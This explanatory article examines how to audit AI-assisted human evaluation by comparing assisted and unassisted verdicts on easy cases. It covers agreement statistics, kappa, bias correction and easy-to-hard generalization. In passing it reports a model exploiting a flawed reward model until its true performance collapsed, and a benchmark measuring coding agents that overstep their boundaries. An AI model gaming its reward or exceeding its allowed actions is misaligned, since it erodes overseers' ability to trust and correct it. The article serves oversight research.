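# Spot-checking AI-assisted evaluations against unassisted human judgments on easy cases

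## How AI-assisted evaluation works and what a spot-check compares

In AI-assisted evaluation, a person judges an AI output after seeing material about it from another AI, such as a critique, search results or a suggested verdict. AI developers want this help because they train their systems partly on human judgments, and models now produce work that people struggle to judge alone. The help can also mislead people. A spot-check tests for this on easy cases, which people can judge reliably without AI. Some people judge these cases with the help and others judge them without it. An auditor then calculates the agreement rate, which is the share of cases where the verdicts match.

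In code review, one rater might reject a two-thousand-line change written by a model after consulting a second model's list of suspected bugs, while another rater accepts a ten-line change without AI help. Comparing their verdicts would reveal little, because they are about different code. For a spot-check, someone else judges the same ten lines with an AI critique, even though the change is short enough to judge without one, and that verdict is compared with the unassisted one. The long change is the reason for using AI critiques, but it is not part of the comparison.

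In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of help at OpenAI. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that writes critiques of code, and gave its comments to paid contractors as a pre-filled draft review. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. The assisted reviews were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, but also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. Contractors took a median of about fifty minutes to write a review, even though the code snippets were typically short.

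### How a verdict reaches the model

People can't read everything a model writes during training, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) they rate or rank a limited number of outputs. Developers fit a reward model to those judgments. The reward model then scores new outputs in place of a person, and training pushes the original model toward whatever scores well. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes reward modeling as separating what the system should achieve from how it achieves it.

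An error in the verdicts affects the later steps in this chain. Suppose the critique model tends to miss absent permission checks, and assisted raters, trusting it, accept code without them. The reward model learns to score such code as acceptable. Training then doesn't discourage it, and may encourage it if leaving out the checks makes code look shorter and tidier. One rater's careless mistake has little effect among thousands of other verdicts, but a bias shared by all the assisted raters doesn't average out. McAleese and colleagues concede that their critique models may introduce new, consistent biases of this kind even while removing some human ones.

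A flawed reward becomes less reliable as a model is optimized against it. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari result in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model earned ever higher predicted scores while its actual game score collapsed. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, found a similar pattern in language models. They trained one model to write short stories and another to plan alignment experiments, with a weak grader supplying the reward and a much stronger model standing in for the human expert. The scores from the stronger model rose at first, then fell within a few hundred training steps. The best checkpoint before the fall recovered only 8% of the achievable improvement for the stories and 39% for the plans. The experiment used no human verdicts, so it is evidence about imperfect graders in general and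 not about assisted raters in particular.

Ordinary reward modeling doesn't work when people can't judge the outputs. For such cases, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling. People first train an agent on tasks they can evaluate unaided. That agent then helps them evaluate a more capable agent while they train it, and the process repeats, with agent *k* − 1 helping to evaluate agent *k*. One of the proposal's examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every training signal would take far too long, so an assistant summarizes the plot, checks the grammar and describes how the characters develop, and the person uses those reports to judge the novel. People first train the assistant on these narrower tasks in the same way.

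The scheme rests on two assumptions. Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, state a second assumption, that judging the assistance is simpler than judging the task itself. For example, confirming a bug that someone has pointed out takes less work than finding it. The second assumption is more plausible for what a critique contains than for what it leaves out. A rater can check a reported bug by looking at the relevant line, but to check that the critique has missed nothing, she would have to review the whole change, which is the job she needed help with. Leike and colleagues raise the related worry that if an evaluation neglects some aspect of the outcome, the new agent may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction.

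As the recursion continues, people do a smaller share of the evaluating and rely on assistants for the rest. Leike and colleagues leave open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger ones in the next or whether training can reduce them. A spot-check is a modest way to look for such mistakes in cases where a person can still recognize them.

Much of the early evidence for AI help also comes from easy cases. Saunders and colleagues found that people identified about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques. Leike, Wu and Yeh, presenting the work for OpenAI, cautioned that the task was not difficult, since people need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary.

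### Running the spot-check

The procedure goes like this:

1. Write down what counts as easy before anyone sees a verdict. For code, the rule might be under twenty lines, one file and no outside libraries.
2. Draw cases at random from everything that meets the rule.
3. Collect two sets of verdicts on those cases from different people. One group sees the AI material exactly as raters see it in normal work, and the other group sees none.
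4. Compare the verdicts case by case and compute the agreement rate.
5. Investigate the disagreements. A more expert reviewer, with more time, works out which verdict was right and what went wrong with the other.
6. Decide what to do with the assisted verdicts. The auditor might keep them, change the form of the help, retrain the raters, or discard a batch before it reaches the reward model.

The random draw may sound fussy, but people left to choose their own cases choose oddly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports on workshops in which participants supervised an AI that graded students' tests. Some checked the tests that were easiest or most fun to grade. Others went for tests with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse. Either habit yields an agreement rate that reflects the checker's taste as well as the quality of the help. Hunting for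 suspicious cases is no sure gain either. Ye and Benton tried choosing outputs for expert feedback by how much the grader's own scores varied, or by how far grader and expert disagreed, and the graders they built from that feedback were no better than with random choice. (They wanted to improve a grader, though, which is a different aim from auditing one.)

The groups have to be different people because a rater who has read a critique can no longer judge the case unassisted. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) followed this rule at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, which compared ten forms of AI help with fact-checking and used separate raters for each. But two people may disagree for reasons unrelated to AI. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, an insider's defence of OpenAI's strategy, puts agreement between labelers on the company's API tasks at around 70–80%.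 Agreement should be higher on easy cases, but an auditor still needs a second unassisted verdict on some of them to know how much disagreement is ordinary.

Another design uses the same person for both judgments. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-evaluation tool in which reviewers must finish their own assessment before they see the AI's, and the tool then shows the differences side by side. This removes the variation between people, but it also changes what the auditor measures, because a reviewer who has already committed to a verdict may resist a bad critique that would have persuaded a rater who saw it from the start. Jain and colleagues point to earlier work in which making an initial decision first reduced over-reliance, that is, following the AI's help when it is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the concern that a rater who is instead given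 a persuasive ready-made answer might always defer to the assistant.

Most of the information is in the disagreements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 282 of 300 pairs of verdicts match, an agreement rate of 94%. The auditor investigates the 18 mismatches and finds that 11 are real bugs that the critique pointed out and the unassisted rater missed, 5 are bugs that the critique made up and the assisted rater believed, and 2 come from a vague instruction. If 16 of the 18 had been made-up bugs, the rate would still have been 94%, but the auditor should have reached a different decision. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, warns that AI help can likewise raise raters' average accuracy while making them less accurate wherever the AI is wrong, and that this harm shows only when someone splits the cases by whether the AI was right.

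No published study appears to have run this whole audit and then scored the assisted verdicts on hard cases, which people cannot judge reliably without AI. McAleese and colleagues come closest to the comparison between assisted and unassisted judgments. They ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", and wherever it reported a problem, they asked people to check the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of those cases, the reviewers found that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate replication without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Selection must explain part of that gap, since the assisted reviewers saw only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged. The comparison also has no answer key, so it can't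 separate real bugs that the critiques revealed from false complaints that reviewers accepted because of the critiques.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes a test in which people judged, without running the code, whether solutions to coding problems were correct. Their judgments were checked against test cases. They were more accurate on average with a critic's help, but the error bars were too wide to rule out chance. A spot-check is likely to be similarly noisy.

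### Finding cases that are easy

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) lists several things that make a question hard for people: it may need special training or take a long time, people may feel unsure of their answers, equally qualified people may disagree, or a reliable method may exist but cost too much. An auditor can select easy cases by reversing most of these criteria, and each reversed criterion gives a different sample.

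Identifying easy cases by features of the task takes the least work, because it requires no verdicts. Hase and colleagues sorted questions by school grade, expert rating, the cognitive skill required, question length, answer length and number of reasoning steps. For school arithmetic problems, they counted two or three steps as easy and six or more as hard. They found that the measures differ in practice, so a question can be easy by one measure and hard by another. Similarly, a code change of only ten lines may contain a timing error that takes an expert all afternoon to find.

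Rater confidence is closer to what the auditor wants to know, but people are sometimes confident and wrong, and a neat-looking error will look like an easy case. Agreement among unassisted raters guards against one person's overconfidence, but not against a mistake that everybody makes. If the auditor picks cases because unassisted raters agreed on them and then reuses those verdicts in the comparison, the agreement rate will be too high, because the selection has already removed the cases where unassisted judgment varies. Using new raters for the comparison avoids this problem.

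The remaining option is the AI's own confidence, which is attractive because a program can compute it for every case. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking model fifty times on each of 1,918 sentences and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common answer. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of unassisted people 71.3%. The other 1,638 sentences were much easier for the AI but still hard for people, since the published totals imply that the majority vote was wrong on about 18% of them. A sample of those sentences would give the auditor a poor unassisted standard and would seldom include a case where the AI's help was misleading. The mismatch also occurs outside fact-checking. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that most human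 measures of difficulty track difficulty for models weakly or not at all. The most useful cases for a spot-check are probably those that people find easy and the AI sometimes gets wrong.

### What a good result could say about hard cases

If a spot-check finds good agreement on ten-line changes, the auditing question is whether that agreement predicts the quality of assisted verdicts on harder cases, such as a two-thousand-line change. People often confuse this with a question about training, which is whether a model trained only on easy labelled examples does well on hard ones. Hase and colleagues call that easy-to-hard generalization, and they tested it by fitting models to easy questions and scoring them on hard questions with known answers. An audit tests a person using an AI critique, and no model needs to learn anything from the sample.

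Models trained on easy labels might generalize well to hard cases even if agreement on easy cases doesn't predict how accurate assisted raters are on hard ones. Suppose five versions of a critique tool all reach 97% agreement on ten-line changes, but raters using them are right anywhere from 60% to 90% of the time on long changes, depending on the version. The agreement rate would then be useless for choosing a tool. To answer the auditing question, someone would have to measure the agreement rate of several forms of help on easy cases, then score the assisted verdicts on hard cases against expert answers. Most published evidence is about training instead. It is relevant to the audit because the critique model is itself a trained model, and its behaviour on long code depends on how well it generalizes. But the evidence is indirect because it leaves out the rater.

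*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* calls it a "leap of faith" to rely on generalization for tasks that people can't evaluate, and *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* compares doing so to "flying blind". The second essay accepts that reward models generalize all the time from the outputs that people rate to the ones they don't, on the grounds that developers draw the rated tasks at random from all the tasks. That defence doesn't apply to a spot-check on easy cases, which leaves out the hard cases on purpose, so anyone who wants to apply its result to hard cases needs a separate argument.

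There are three views on whether agreement on easy cases is evidence about hard ones. The most hopeful is that it is good evidence, because whatever makes assisted verdicts sound on easy cases mostly carries over to hard ones. A more cautious view is that the evidence gets weaker the further a case is from those people can check. The sceptical view is that agreement cannot establish whether assisted verdicts on hard cases are sound, because an assistant that reports the truth and one that only imitates what people would conclude give the same answers wherever people can judge alone.

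## What the agreement rate does and does not establish

The three views differ on hard cases, but the same arithmetic applies to easy cases under all three. The agreement rate between assisted and unassisted raters limits how much the two groups' error rates can differ on the kind of case sampled. It doesn't show how often both groups make the same mistake, and it doesn't limit errors on harder cases. Most published figures on these problems come from AI judges, which are models that rate outputs in place of a person, but the same arithmetic applies to people who judge with AI help.

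### Agreement and accuracy

Take a yes/no verdict, such as whether a code change is acceptable. Let *a* be the accuracy of the assisted raters and *h* the accuracy of the unassisted ones. If the two groups make their mistakes independently, their verdicts match whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

If both groups are right 95% of the time, the agreement rate is 90.5%. It would also be 90.5% if the unassisted raters were always right and the assisted raters were right 90.5% of the time, or the reverse. An auditor who has a separate estimate of *h* can rearrange the formula to find *a*, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show which group is better.

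The agreement rate is even less informative when the two groups' errors are not independent. If each group is wrong on 5% of cases, they agree on 90% of cases when their mistakes never overlap, but on every case when they make the same mistakes, in which case the spot-check detects none of the errors.

Whatever the pattern of mistakes, the two groups' error rates can't differ by more than the disagreement rate, because when two yes/no verdicts differ, exactly one of them is wrong. Suppose unassisted raters are wrong on 3% of easy cases and the groups disagree on 2%. The assisted raters are then wrong on between 1% and 5%. This limit is the most useful thing good agreement establishes, and it is a reason to sample easy cases, where unassisted error should be small. The auditor still has to estimate the unassisted error rate another way, such as by expert review.

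Mistakes are likely to overlap. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models three language-inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The models tended to fail on the same items, so the panel was worth only about two independent votes. Assisted raters who all read critiques from one model also share a source of error. Unassisted raters may miss a bug for the same reason the critique model does, particularly if that model learned from human reviews.

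Checking whether a judge repeats its verdict is no better as a test of accuracy. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran AI judges repeatedly on pairs of chatbot answers, showing each pair in both orders. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost always repeated their verdicts, yet both strongly favored the answer in a particular position. Qwen chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

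### Base rates and kappa

Agreement is also easy when nearly all outputs deserve the same verdict. Suppose 95% of the sampled outputs are fine and the unassisted raters judge every one correctly. An assisted rater who approves everything without reading it will agree with them 95% of the time and catch none of the bad outputs. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) notes that such lopsided test sets are common in safety evaluation.

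The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each verdict:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In these invented examples, the agreement rate is always the same and kappa is very different:

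| What two raters do with 1,000 outputs | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rejects 500, and 475 of the rejections coincide | 95% | 50% | 0.90 |
| Each rejects 50, and 25 of the rejections coincide | 95% | 90.5% | 0.47 |
| One rejects 50 and the other rejects none | 95% | 95% | 0 |

The agreement rate and kappa can rank the same results in opposite orders. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automatic classifiers that judged whether models' written reasoning was faithful, and grouped the cases by type of hint. The classifiers agreed on 82.3% of cases for one type of hint and 80.8% for another, but kappa was lower for the first type (0.35) than for the second (0.42).

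Reported gaps between agreement and kappa need some care. According to Norman and colleagues, an AI judge that agrees with people 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot comparisons, has a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance correction alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts gives a kappa of 0.70. Their agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, and if kappa includes them, the two numbers describe different sets of cases. They also suggest that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but the kappa formula implies the opposite for raters with similar labeling habits, as the first two rows of the table show.

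Kappa can also mislead when bad outputs are rare. *AdversaBench* (2026) explains that chance agreement then rises so close to observed agreement that kappa can drop sharply even between raters who mostly agree. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) measures how often coding agents overstep their boundaries. Its Gemini-3-Flash judge had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on violations that involved reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rarer kinds of violation.

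The paper attributes the low scores mostly to the rarity of violations. That explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A kappa below zero also means that the judge and the people flagged the same case less often than chance would predict, and when violations are rare, that is close to never. If two raters each flag 3 of 300 outputs and have no flags in common, their kappa is −0.01, even though they agree on the 98% of outputs that neither flagged.

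*Balanced Accuracy* points out that kappa measures consistency with another rater rather than accuracy, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the right answers are available. Once an expert has settled the disputed cases and checked some of the matching ones, the auditor can report two simpler figures: the share of good outputs that assisted raters approved and the share of bad outputs that they rejected. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. The problem with the rater who approves everything is then easy to see, because that rater gets 100% on the first figure, 0% on the second and 50% on average.

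### What a clean sample rules out

If the spot-check finds no disagreement in 300 randomly drawn easy cases, the true disagreement rate could still be above zero. If the true rate were 1%, 300 matches in a row would happen about 5% of the time, so the auditor can put the 95% upper bound near 1%. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on an event's rate is roughly 3/*n* after *n* cases without the event.

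That 1% bound is for all easy cases, and the bound for bad outputs alone is much weaker. If 5% of the outputs are bad, a sample of 300 contains about 15 of them. Even if the assisted raters reject all 15, the upper bound on the share of bad easy outputs they would miss is about 18%, using the exact calculation because 3/*n* is less accurate for so small a number. To lower that bound to 1%, the auditor would need about 300 bad outputs, which means drawing about 6,000 cases at random.

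The rule also requires the cases to be independent. Ten raters who judge thirty cases each don't provide 300 independent tests, because a rater who has misunderstood the instructions may repeat the same mistake on all thirty.

Now add the hard cases. Suppose 60% of all outputs are easy, and suppose the unassisted verdicts on them are right, so that every disagreement is an assisted error. Then:

total error = 0.6 × error on easy cases + 0.4 × error on hard cases

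Finding no disagreement in 300 easy cases limits the error rate on easy cases to 1%. The error rate on the other cases could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the total error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 40.6%. Finding no disagreement in 3,000 easy cases would lower the upper limit only to 40.06%.

If assisted raters did at least as well as a coin toss on hard cases, the total would be at most 20.6%. The sample doesn't support that assumption, and misleading help could push raters below chance. The three views, in effect, make different assumptions about how well assisted raters do on hard cases, which the sample doesn't measure.

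An auditor can also unintentionally remove the harder cases from a sample by keeping only those on which raters agree. Suppose two unassisted people judge the same 300 cases and agree on 240. The assisted verdict matches them on 228 of those, so an auditor who drops the other 60 cases reports 95% agreement. On each dropped case, the assisted verdict must match one person and contradict the other. Comparing it with one of the two at random would give about 30 more matches, for an overall agreement of about 86%. Using fresh raters for the comparison, as described earlier, doesn't restore the dropped cases.

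Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, had five people rate each of many thousands of replies in scripted conversations. They found that AI judges did not reliably predict the human ratings. Such a judge would probably do better on the replies where all five people agreed. Reporting only its score on those replies, without saying what share of the total they made up, would make the judge look better than it was overall.

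Selecting cases by how sure people feel can have a similar effect. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three annotators labelled 150 pairs and said how certain they were. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters, was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three felt certain and 0.270 on the rest. Agreement was higher when the annotators felt certain, but 0.545 is still far from perfect agreement, which is 1, so people's confident labels can't be assumed to be correct.

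*Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) scored each of three AI judges only on the items where the other two agreed. This filtering seems more likely to raise the reported agreement, since the remaining items tend to be easier, though the paper calls it conservative because it avoids inflating agreement on ambiguous cases. Dropping disputed cases can be reasonable when they have no right answer, but the result then applies only to the remaining cases, and the auditor should report how many there are.

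### Correcting AI ratings with human labels

Human labels can correct an overall estimate as well as test the AI's ratings. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's outputs is acceptable. An AI judge rates all of them, and people label a small sample. The developer can compare the labels with the judge's ratings to see how the judge errs, then adjust its overall approval rate to account for those errors.

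Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let *p* be the share of outputs that the judge approves, *s* the share of acceptable outputs that it approves, and *r* the share of unacceptable outputs that it rejects. Then:

true share = (*p* + *r* − 1) / (*s* + *r* − 1)

One of the paper's running examples is a judge with *s* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.7. If half the outputs are acceptable, the judge approves 60% of them, because it approves 30% of the unacceptable outputs and rejects 10% of the acceptable ones. Putting 0.6 into the formula gives the true share, 50%. This judge overestimates a model's share of acceptable outputs when the true share is below 75% and underestimates it when the true share is above 75%.

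Lee and colleagues applied the correction to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Using a tenth of the human votes to measure the judge's errors, they brought the bias close to zero for all six models they tested, but the 95% intervals were still 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they examined on this data was accurate enough for corrected AI ratings to give a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. By their formula, a judge that is equally good at recognizing acceptable and unacceptable outputs must be right at least about 85% of the time for the corrected ratings to be more precise.

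Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the AI's average rating over all outputs and subtracts the average amount by which AI ratings exceed human ratings in the labelled sample. If the AI approves 82% of all outputs, and in the sample it approves 81% where people approve 76%, the estimate is 82 − 5 = 77%. The method doesn't require assumptions about what kinds of errors the AI judge makes, but it can be imprecise when there are few human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the judge's error rates together with the failure rate of the model being evaluated, and restricts the error rates to a range that is plausible given the labelled data. This approach introduces a little bias but reduces noise.

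Shen and colleagues also warn that a single pair of error rates lumps together cases of different difficulty. When they grouped cases by the judge's confidence and used separate error rates for each group, their method had up to about 30% lower mean squared error than the strongest alternative. This version needs human labels in every group, which a spot-check on easy cases doesn't provide.

In a hypothetical example, assisted raters' approval rate is too high by 1 percentage point on easy cases and 15 points on hard ones. If 60% of cases are easy, the overall approval rate is too high by 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 15 = 6.6 points. An auditor who measures the bias only on easy cases subtracts 1 point and leaves an error of 5.6 points. The corrected figure may well do more harm than the raw one, because readers will believe the auditor has dealt with the bias.

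Lee and colleagues claim that their estimator stays unbiased when the share of acceptable outputs differs between the labelled sample and the cases of interest, provided the judge's error rates on good outputs and on bad ones are the same in both sets. They show this in a simulation where the labelled sample contains anywhere from 25% to 75% acceptable outputs and the cases of interest contain 50%. But moving from easy to hard cases is likely to change the error rates. Suppose the raters approve 99% of good outputs and reject 97% of bad ones on easy cases, but only 95% and 60% on hard cases. If half the hard outputs are acceptable, the raters approve 67.5% of all hard outputs. Correcting with the error rates from easy cases lowers this only to 67.2%, when the true share is 50%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when features such as length or style affect the judge differently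 in the two sets, and they suggest measuring the error rates separately for each type of case.

### Why reweighting needs at least some hard cases

Survey researchers often correct a lopsided sample by weighting each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample, so a group that makes up 20% of the population but 10% of the sample counts double. If hard cases make up 40% of the population but none of the spot-check, their weight would be 40% divided by zero, which is undefined. Reweighting the easy cases can't make up for the missing hard ones, and neither can collecting more easy cases.

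A few hard cases make a big difference. Say 10 of the 300 sampled cases are hard, and experts determine the right verdicts. Each hard case then gets a weight of 12 and each easy one about 0.6. The estimate is noisy, but it exists. If the assisted raters are right on all 300, the upper bound on their hard-case error drops from 100% to about 26%, and the bound on total error drops from 40.6% to about 11%. (The two component bounds hold together with about 90% confidence, a little less than the usual 95%.)

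Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, builds a study design on this idea. An AI rates every output, and people rate a random subset. The investigator sets the probability that each output goes to a person, and each human correction to an AI rating counts in inverse proportion to that probability. A correction to an output with a one-in-ten chance of review therefore counts ten times. The estimate remains valid even if the AI predicts human ratings poorly, because the investigator controls the sampling, but every type of output must have some chance of human review.

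The savings depend on how well the AI predicts people. In one of Kim's calculations, the AI ratings account for 70% of the variation in human ratings, and 65 human ratings plus 2,000 AI ratings are as precise as 200 human ratings alone. Even with unlimited AI ratings, matching that precision would take at least 60 human ratings. In another calculation, the AI predicts people well on half of 1,000 outputs and poorly on the other half, and the cheapest design assigns 33 human reviews to the first half and 61 to the second. If the AI predicts people worst on hard cases, spot-checking easy cases puts human effort in the wrong place for this purpose.

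Kim criticizes a practice similar to the spot-check, in which researchers compare AI ratings with expert ratings on a convenient sample and stop using the experts if agreement passes some threshold. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which the weighted kappa between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. An average would hide that range, and so would a sample drawn from the easiest dimensions to rate.

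By definition, people can't judge hard cases reliably without help, so ordinary human labels aren't good enough for them. The trusted verdict has to come from more expert reviewers, much longer review or some later outcome. The formulas treat the human label as the truth, so they can't correct errors in it.

### When the data can't reveal a bias

All of these corrections rely on labels from outside the AI ratings. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that, for a common method, the bias can't be detected from the ratings alone, however many there are.

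The method applies when a judge compares answers in pairs. A statistical model gives each answer a quality score and assumes that the judge is more likely to prefer the answer with the higher score. To allow for a judge who likes long answers, researchers add a bonus for length and try to estimate it from the judge's choices. But raising the quality score of every long answer by one unit and cutting the length bonus by one unit leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Researchers therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether the judge is biased toward long answers or the long answers are better.

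Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 collections of verdicts from four AI judges. Every size of bonus they tried fitted the choices equally well, and a 26-fold increase in the number of comparisons didn't change that. Software will still print an estimate of the bonus, but it depends on a starting assumption, usually that length has nothing to do with quality. When that assumption is wrong, correcting for length makes the results worse. On a set of news summaries where people gave longer ones higher scores, the correction reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%.

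A researcher can detect a preference for whichever answer comes first by swapping the order and checking whether the choice changes. The same method works for length if each answer has a short and an elaborate version with the same content. The two versions are then equal in quality by design, so any consistent preference between them is bias. With this design, the comparisons contained information about the size of the bonus for length, and more comparisons added more information.

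The other solution is to use a small set of trusted comparisons. Xu and colleagues turn the length correction on only if the corrected model agrees with these comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With five comparisons, this rule wrongly turned the correction on twice in 6,000 trials. With ten or more, it never did. Because the trials reused only 60 separate collections of answers, Xu and colleagues put the upper bound on the error rate at 6%, much higher than 6,000 independent trials would suggest. When correction was appropriate, the rule turned it on only 22% of the time with five trusted comparisons and 59% of the time with forty.

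A spot-check provides trusted labels only for easy cases. Suppose assisted raters favour tidy-looking code. In ten-line changes, tidy code may usually be better, so the trusted labels give no reason to correct for this preference. In a two-thousand-line change, the same preference might lead raters to accept tidy code that is missing a permission check.

The paired design is more promising here because it doesn't require anyone to know the right verdict. An auditor could give some assisted raters the long change as written and others the same change with neater formatting and more confident comments. Both versions deserve the same verdict, so a difference in approval rates would reveal a bias on a hard case. The comparison would reveal only the biases the auditor thought to test, and it couldn't show whether the change should have been accepted.

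## The case that agreement on easy cases predicts quality on hard ones

A rater who favours tidy code could pass every easy test and still approve a long change with a missing permission check. People who trust easy cases accept that this is possible, but think it unlikely when a capable model assists the rater. They argue that the model learns the concept of a bug, along with many other concepts, during pretraining, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. When it is later trained to write critiques, human labels only indicate which concept to use.

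Similarly, a client might hire an accountant to look for errors in a ledger and show her three obvious ones. She already knows what an accounting error is, so she doesn't need an example of every subtle kind. She uses the examples only to learn that the client wants her to find errors and not, say, unusually large payments. She can then look for errors in a ledger far too complicated for the client to check.

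Success on easy cases is supposed to show that the model has learned the right concept. If a critique model responded to untidy code instead of bugs, it should sometimes flag untidy code that works and miss bugs in tidy code. People would notice these errors in short changes. Good agreement on a varied sample therefore makes the wrong concepts less likely, and the right concept still applies when the code gets longer.

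Researchers can test this argument. If labels mostly point a model to something it has already learned, then a model trained on labeled easy questions should do nearly as well on hard questions as one trained on labeled hard questions.

### Training on easy questions

Hase and colleagues tested that prediction in January 2024, mainly with Llama-2-70b, an open model that Meta had released the year before. They measured the model's accuracy on hard questions after fitting it to easy labelled questions, after fitting it to hard ones, and with no labelled examples at all. Their summary figure, the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR), is the share of the benefit of hard labels that easy labels also provide:

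SGR = (easy-trained − unsupervised) / (hard-trained − unsupervised)

If the model gets 50% of hard questions right without labels, 77% after training on easy questions and 80% after training on hard ones, the SGR is 27/30, or 90%.

The questions came from four public datasets: ARC (school science from grades 3 to 8), MMLU (here, high-school and college questions in mathematics, computing and the sciences), StrategyQA (yes/no trivia that requires combining several facts) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). Besides the six human measures of difficulty described earlier, Hase and colleagues used a model-based measure, under which a question is hard if smaller models assign a low probability to its correct answer. To fit the model, they either put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and left the model unchanged, or used 160 examples. With the 160 examples, they trained a simple classifier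 on the model's internal activations or adjusted a small set of added weights.

With examples in the prompt, easy labels recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. The estimates were 72% for trivia, 79% for arithmetic, 97% for college questions, and 96% to 100% for school science, depending on the measure of difficulty. On MMLU, recovery was near 100% for models from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

Easy labels can even be the better choice. Hase and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some MMLU training questions, making errors twice as common among hard questions as among easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, the model did better on hard questions after training on the easy set than after training on the hard set. Easy labels also gave better results more often than not when the researchers assumed that a hard label costs twice as much and compared training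 sets of equal cost. These results support the hopeful view but also make AI-assisted evaluation less necessary. If a model can learn to handle long changes from clean verdicts on ten-line ones, a developer might not need assisted verdicts on the long ones at all.

The individual estimates are less certain than the range of 70–100% suggests. The 95% interval was ±59 percentage points for the college questions and ±93 points for trivia. Neither result was significant at the 5% level, although the paper describes its results as significant overall. The intervals are wide because the ratio's denominator can be small. Across all the MMLU questions, ten solved examples raised accuracy only from 48% to 57%, so changing either term by a point or two changes the ratio a lot. When Hase and colleagues scored the models on questions of every difficulty, the intervals narrowed to ±27 points for MMLU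 and ±32 for trivia, and the estimates stayed high.

A model can also have a high SGR and still make many errors, because SGR only compares easy training with hard training. Llama-2-70b got about 43% of the MMLU questions wrong even when its examples came from the whole range of difficulty. An auditor wants to know how often the verdicts on hard cases are correct, and that rate can be low even when the SGR is 97%.

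To test whether the model had learned only how to format an answer from the labels, Hase and colleagues tried trivially simple examples in the right format for MMLU and StrategyQA. Accuracy on hard questions varied with the difficulty of the examples even though the format stayed the same, and in three of four comparisons the best real examples significantly outperformed the trivial ones. They suggest that easy examples may instead lead the model to draw on an internal representation of truth that works across subjects and levels of difficulty. Such a representation would support the view that agreement on easy cases predicts quality on hard ones, but their experiments didn't look for it.

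They also acknowledge several limits. Scoring the models required hard questions with known answers, so the results may not extend to questions that almost no human effort can settle, such as open scientific problems. They couldn't rule out that the test questions were in the models' pretraining data, in which case a model might remember a hard answer instead of working it out. Recovery also fell as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

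### Evaluators trained on easy problems

The models in that study answered questions, whereas an auditor is interested in models that judge answers from people or other models. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied such evaluators two months later in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They used MATH, a collection of competition problems graded from level 1 to 5, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and 4 and 5 as hard. They trained evaluators on solutions to easy problems, then used these evaluators to score solutions to hard ones, for which the training data contained no answers. This is the closest published parallel to a critique model that people can check on short code but also use on long code.

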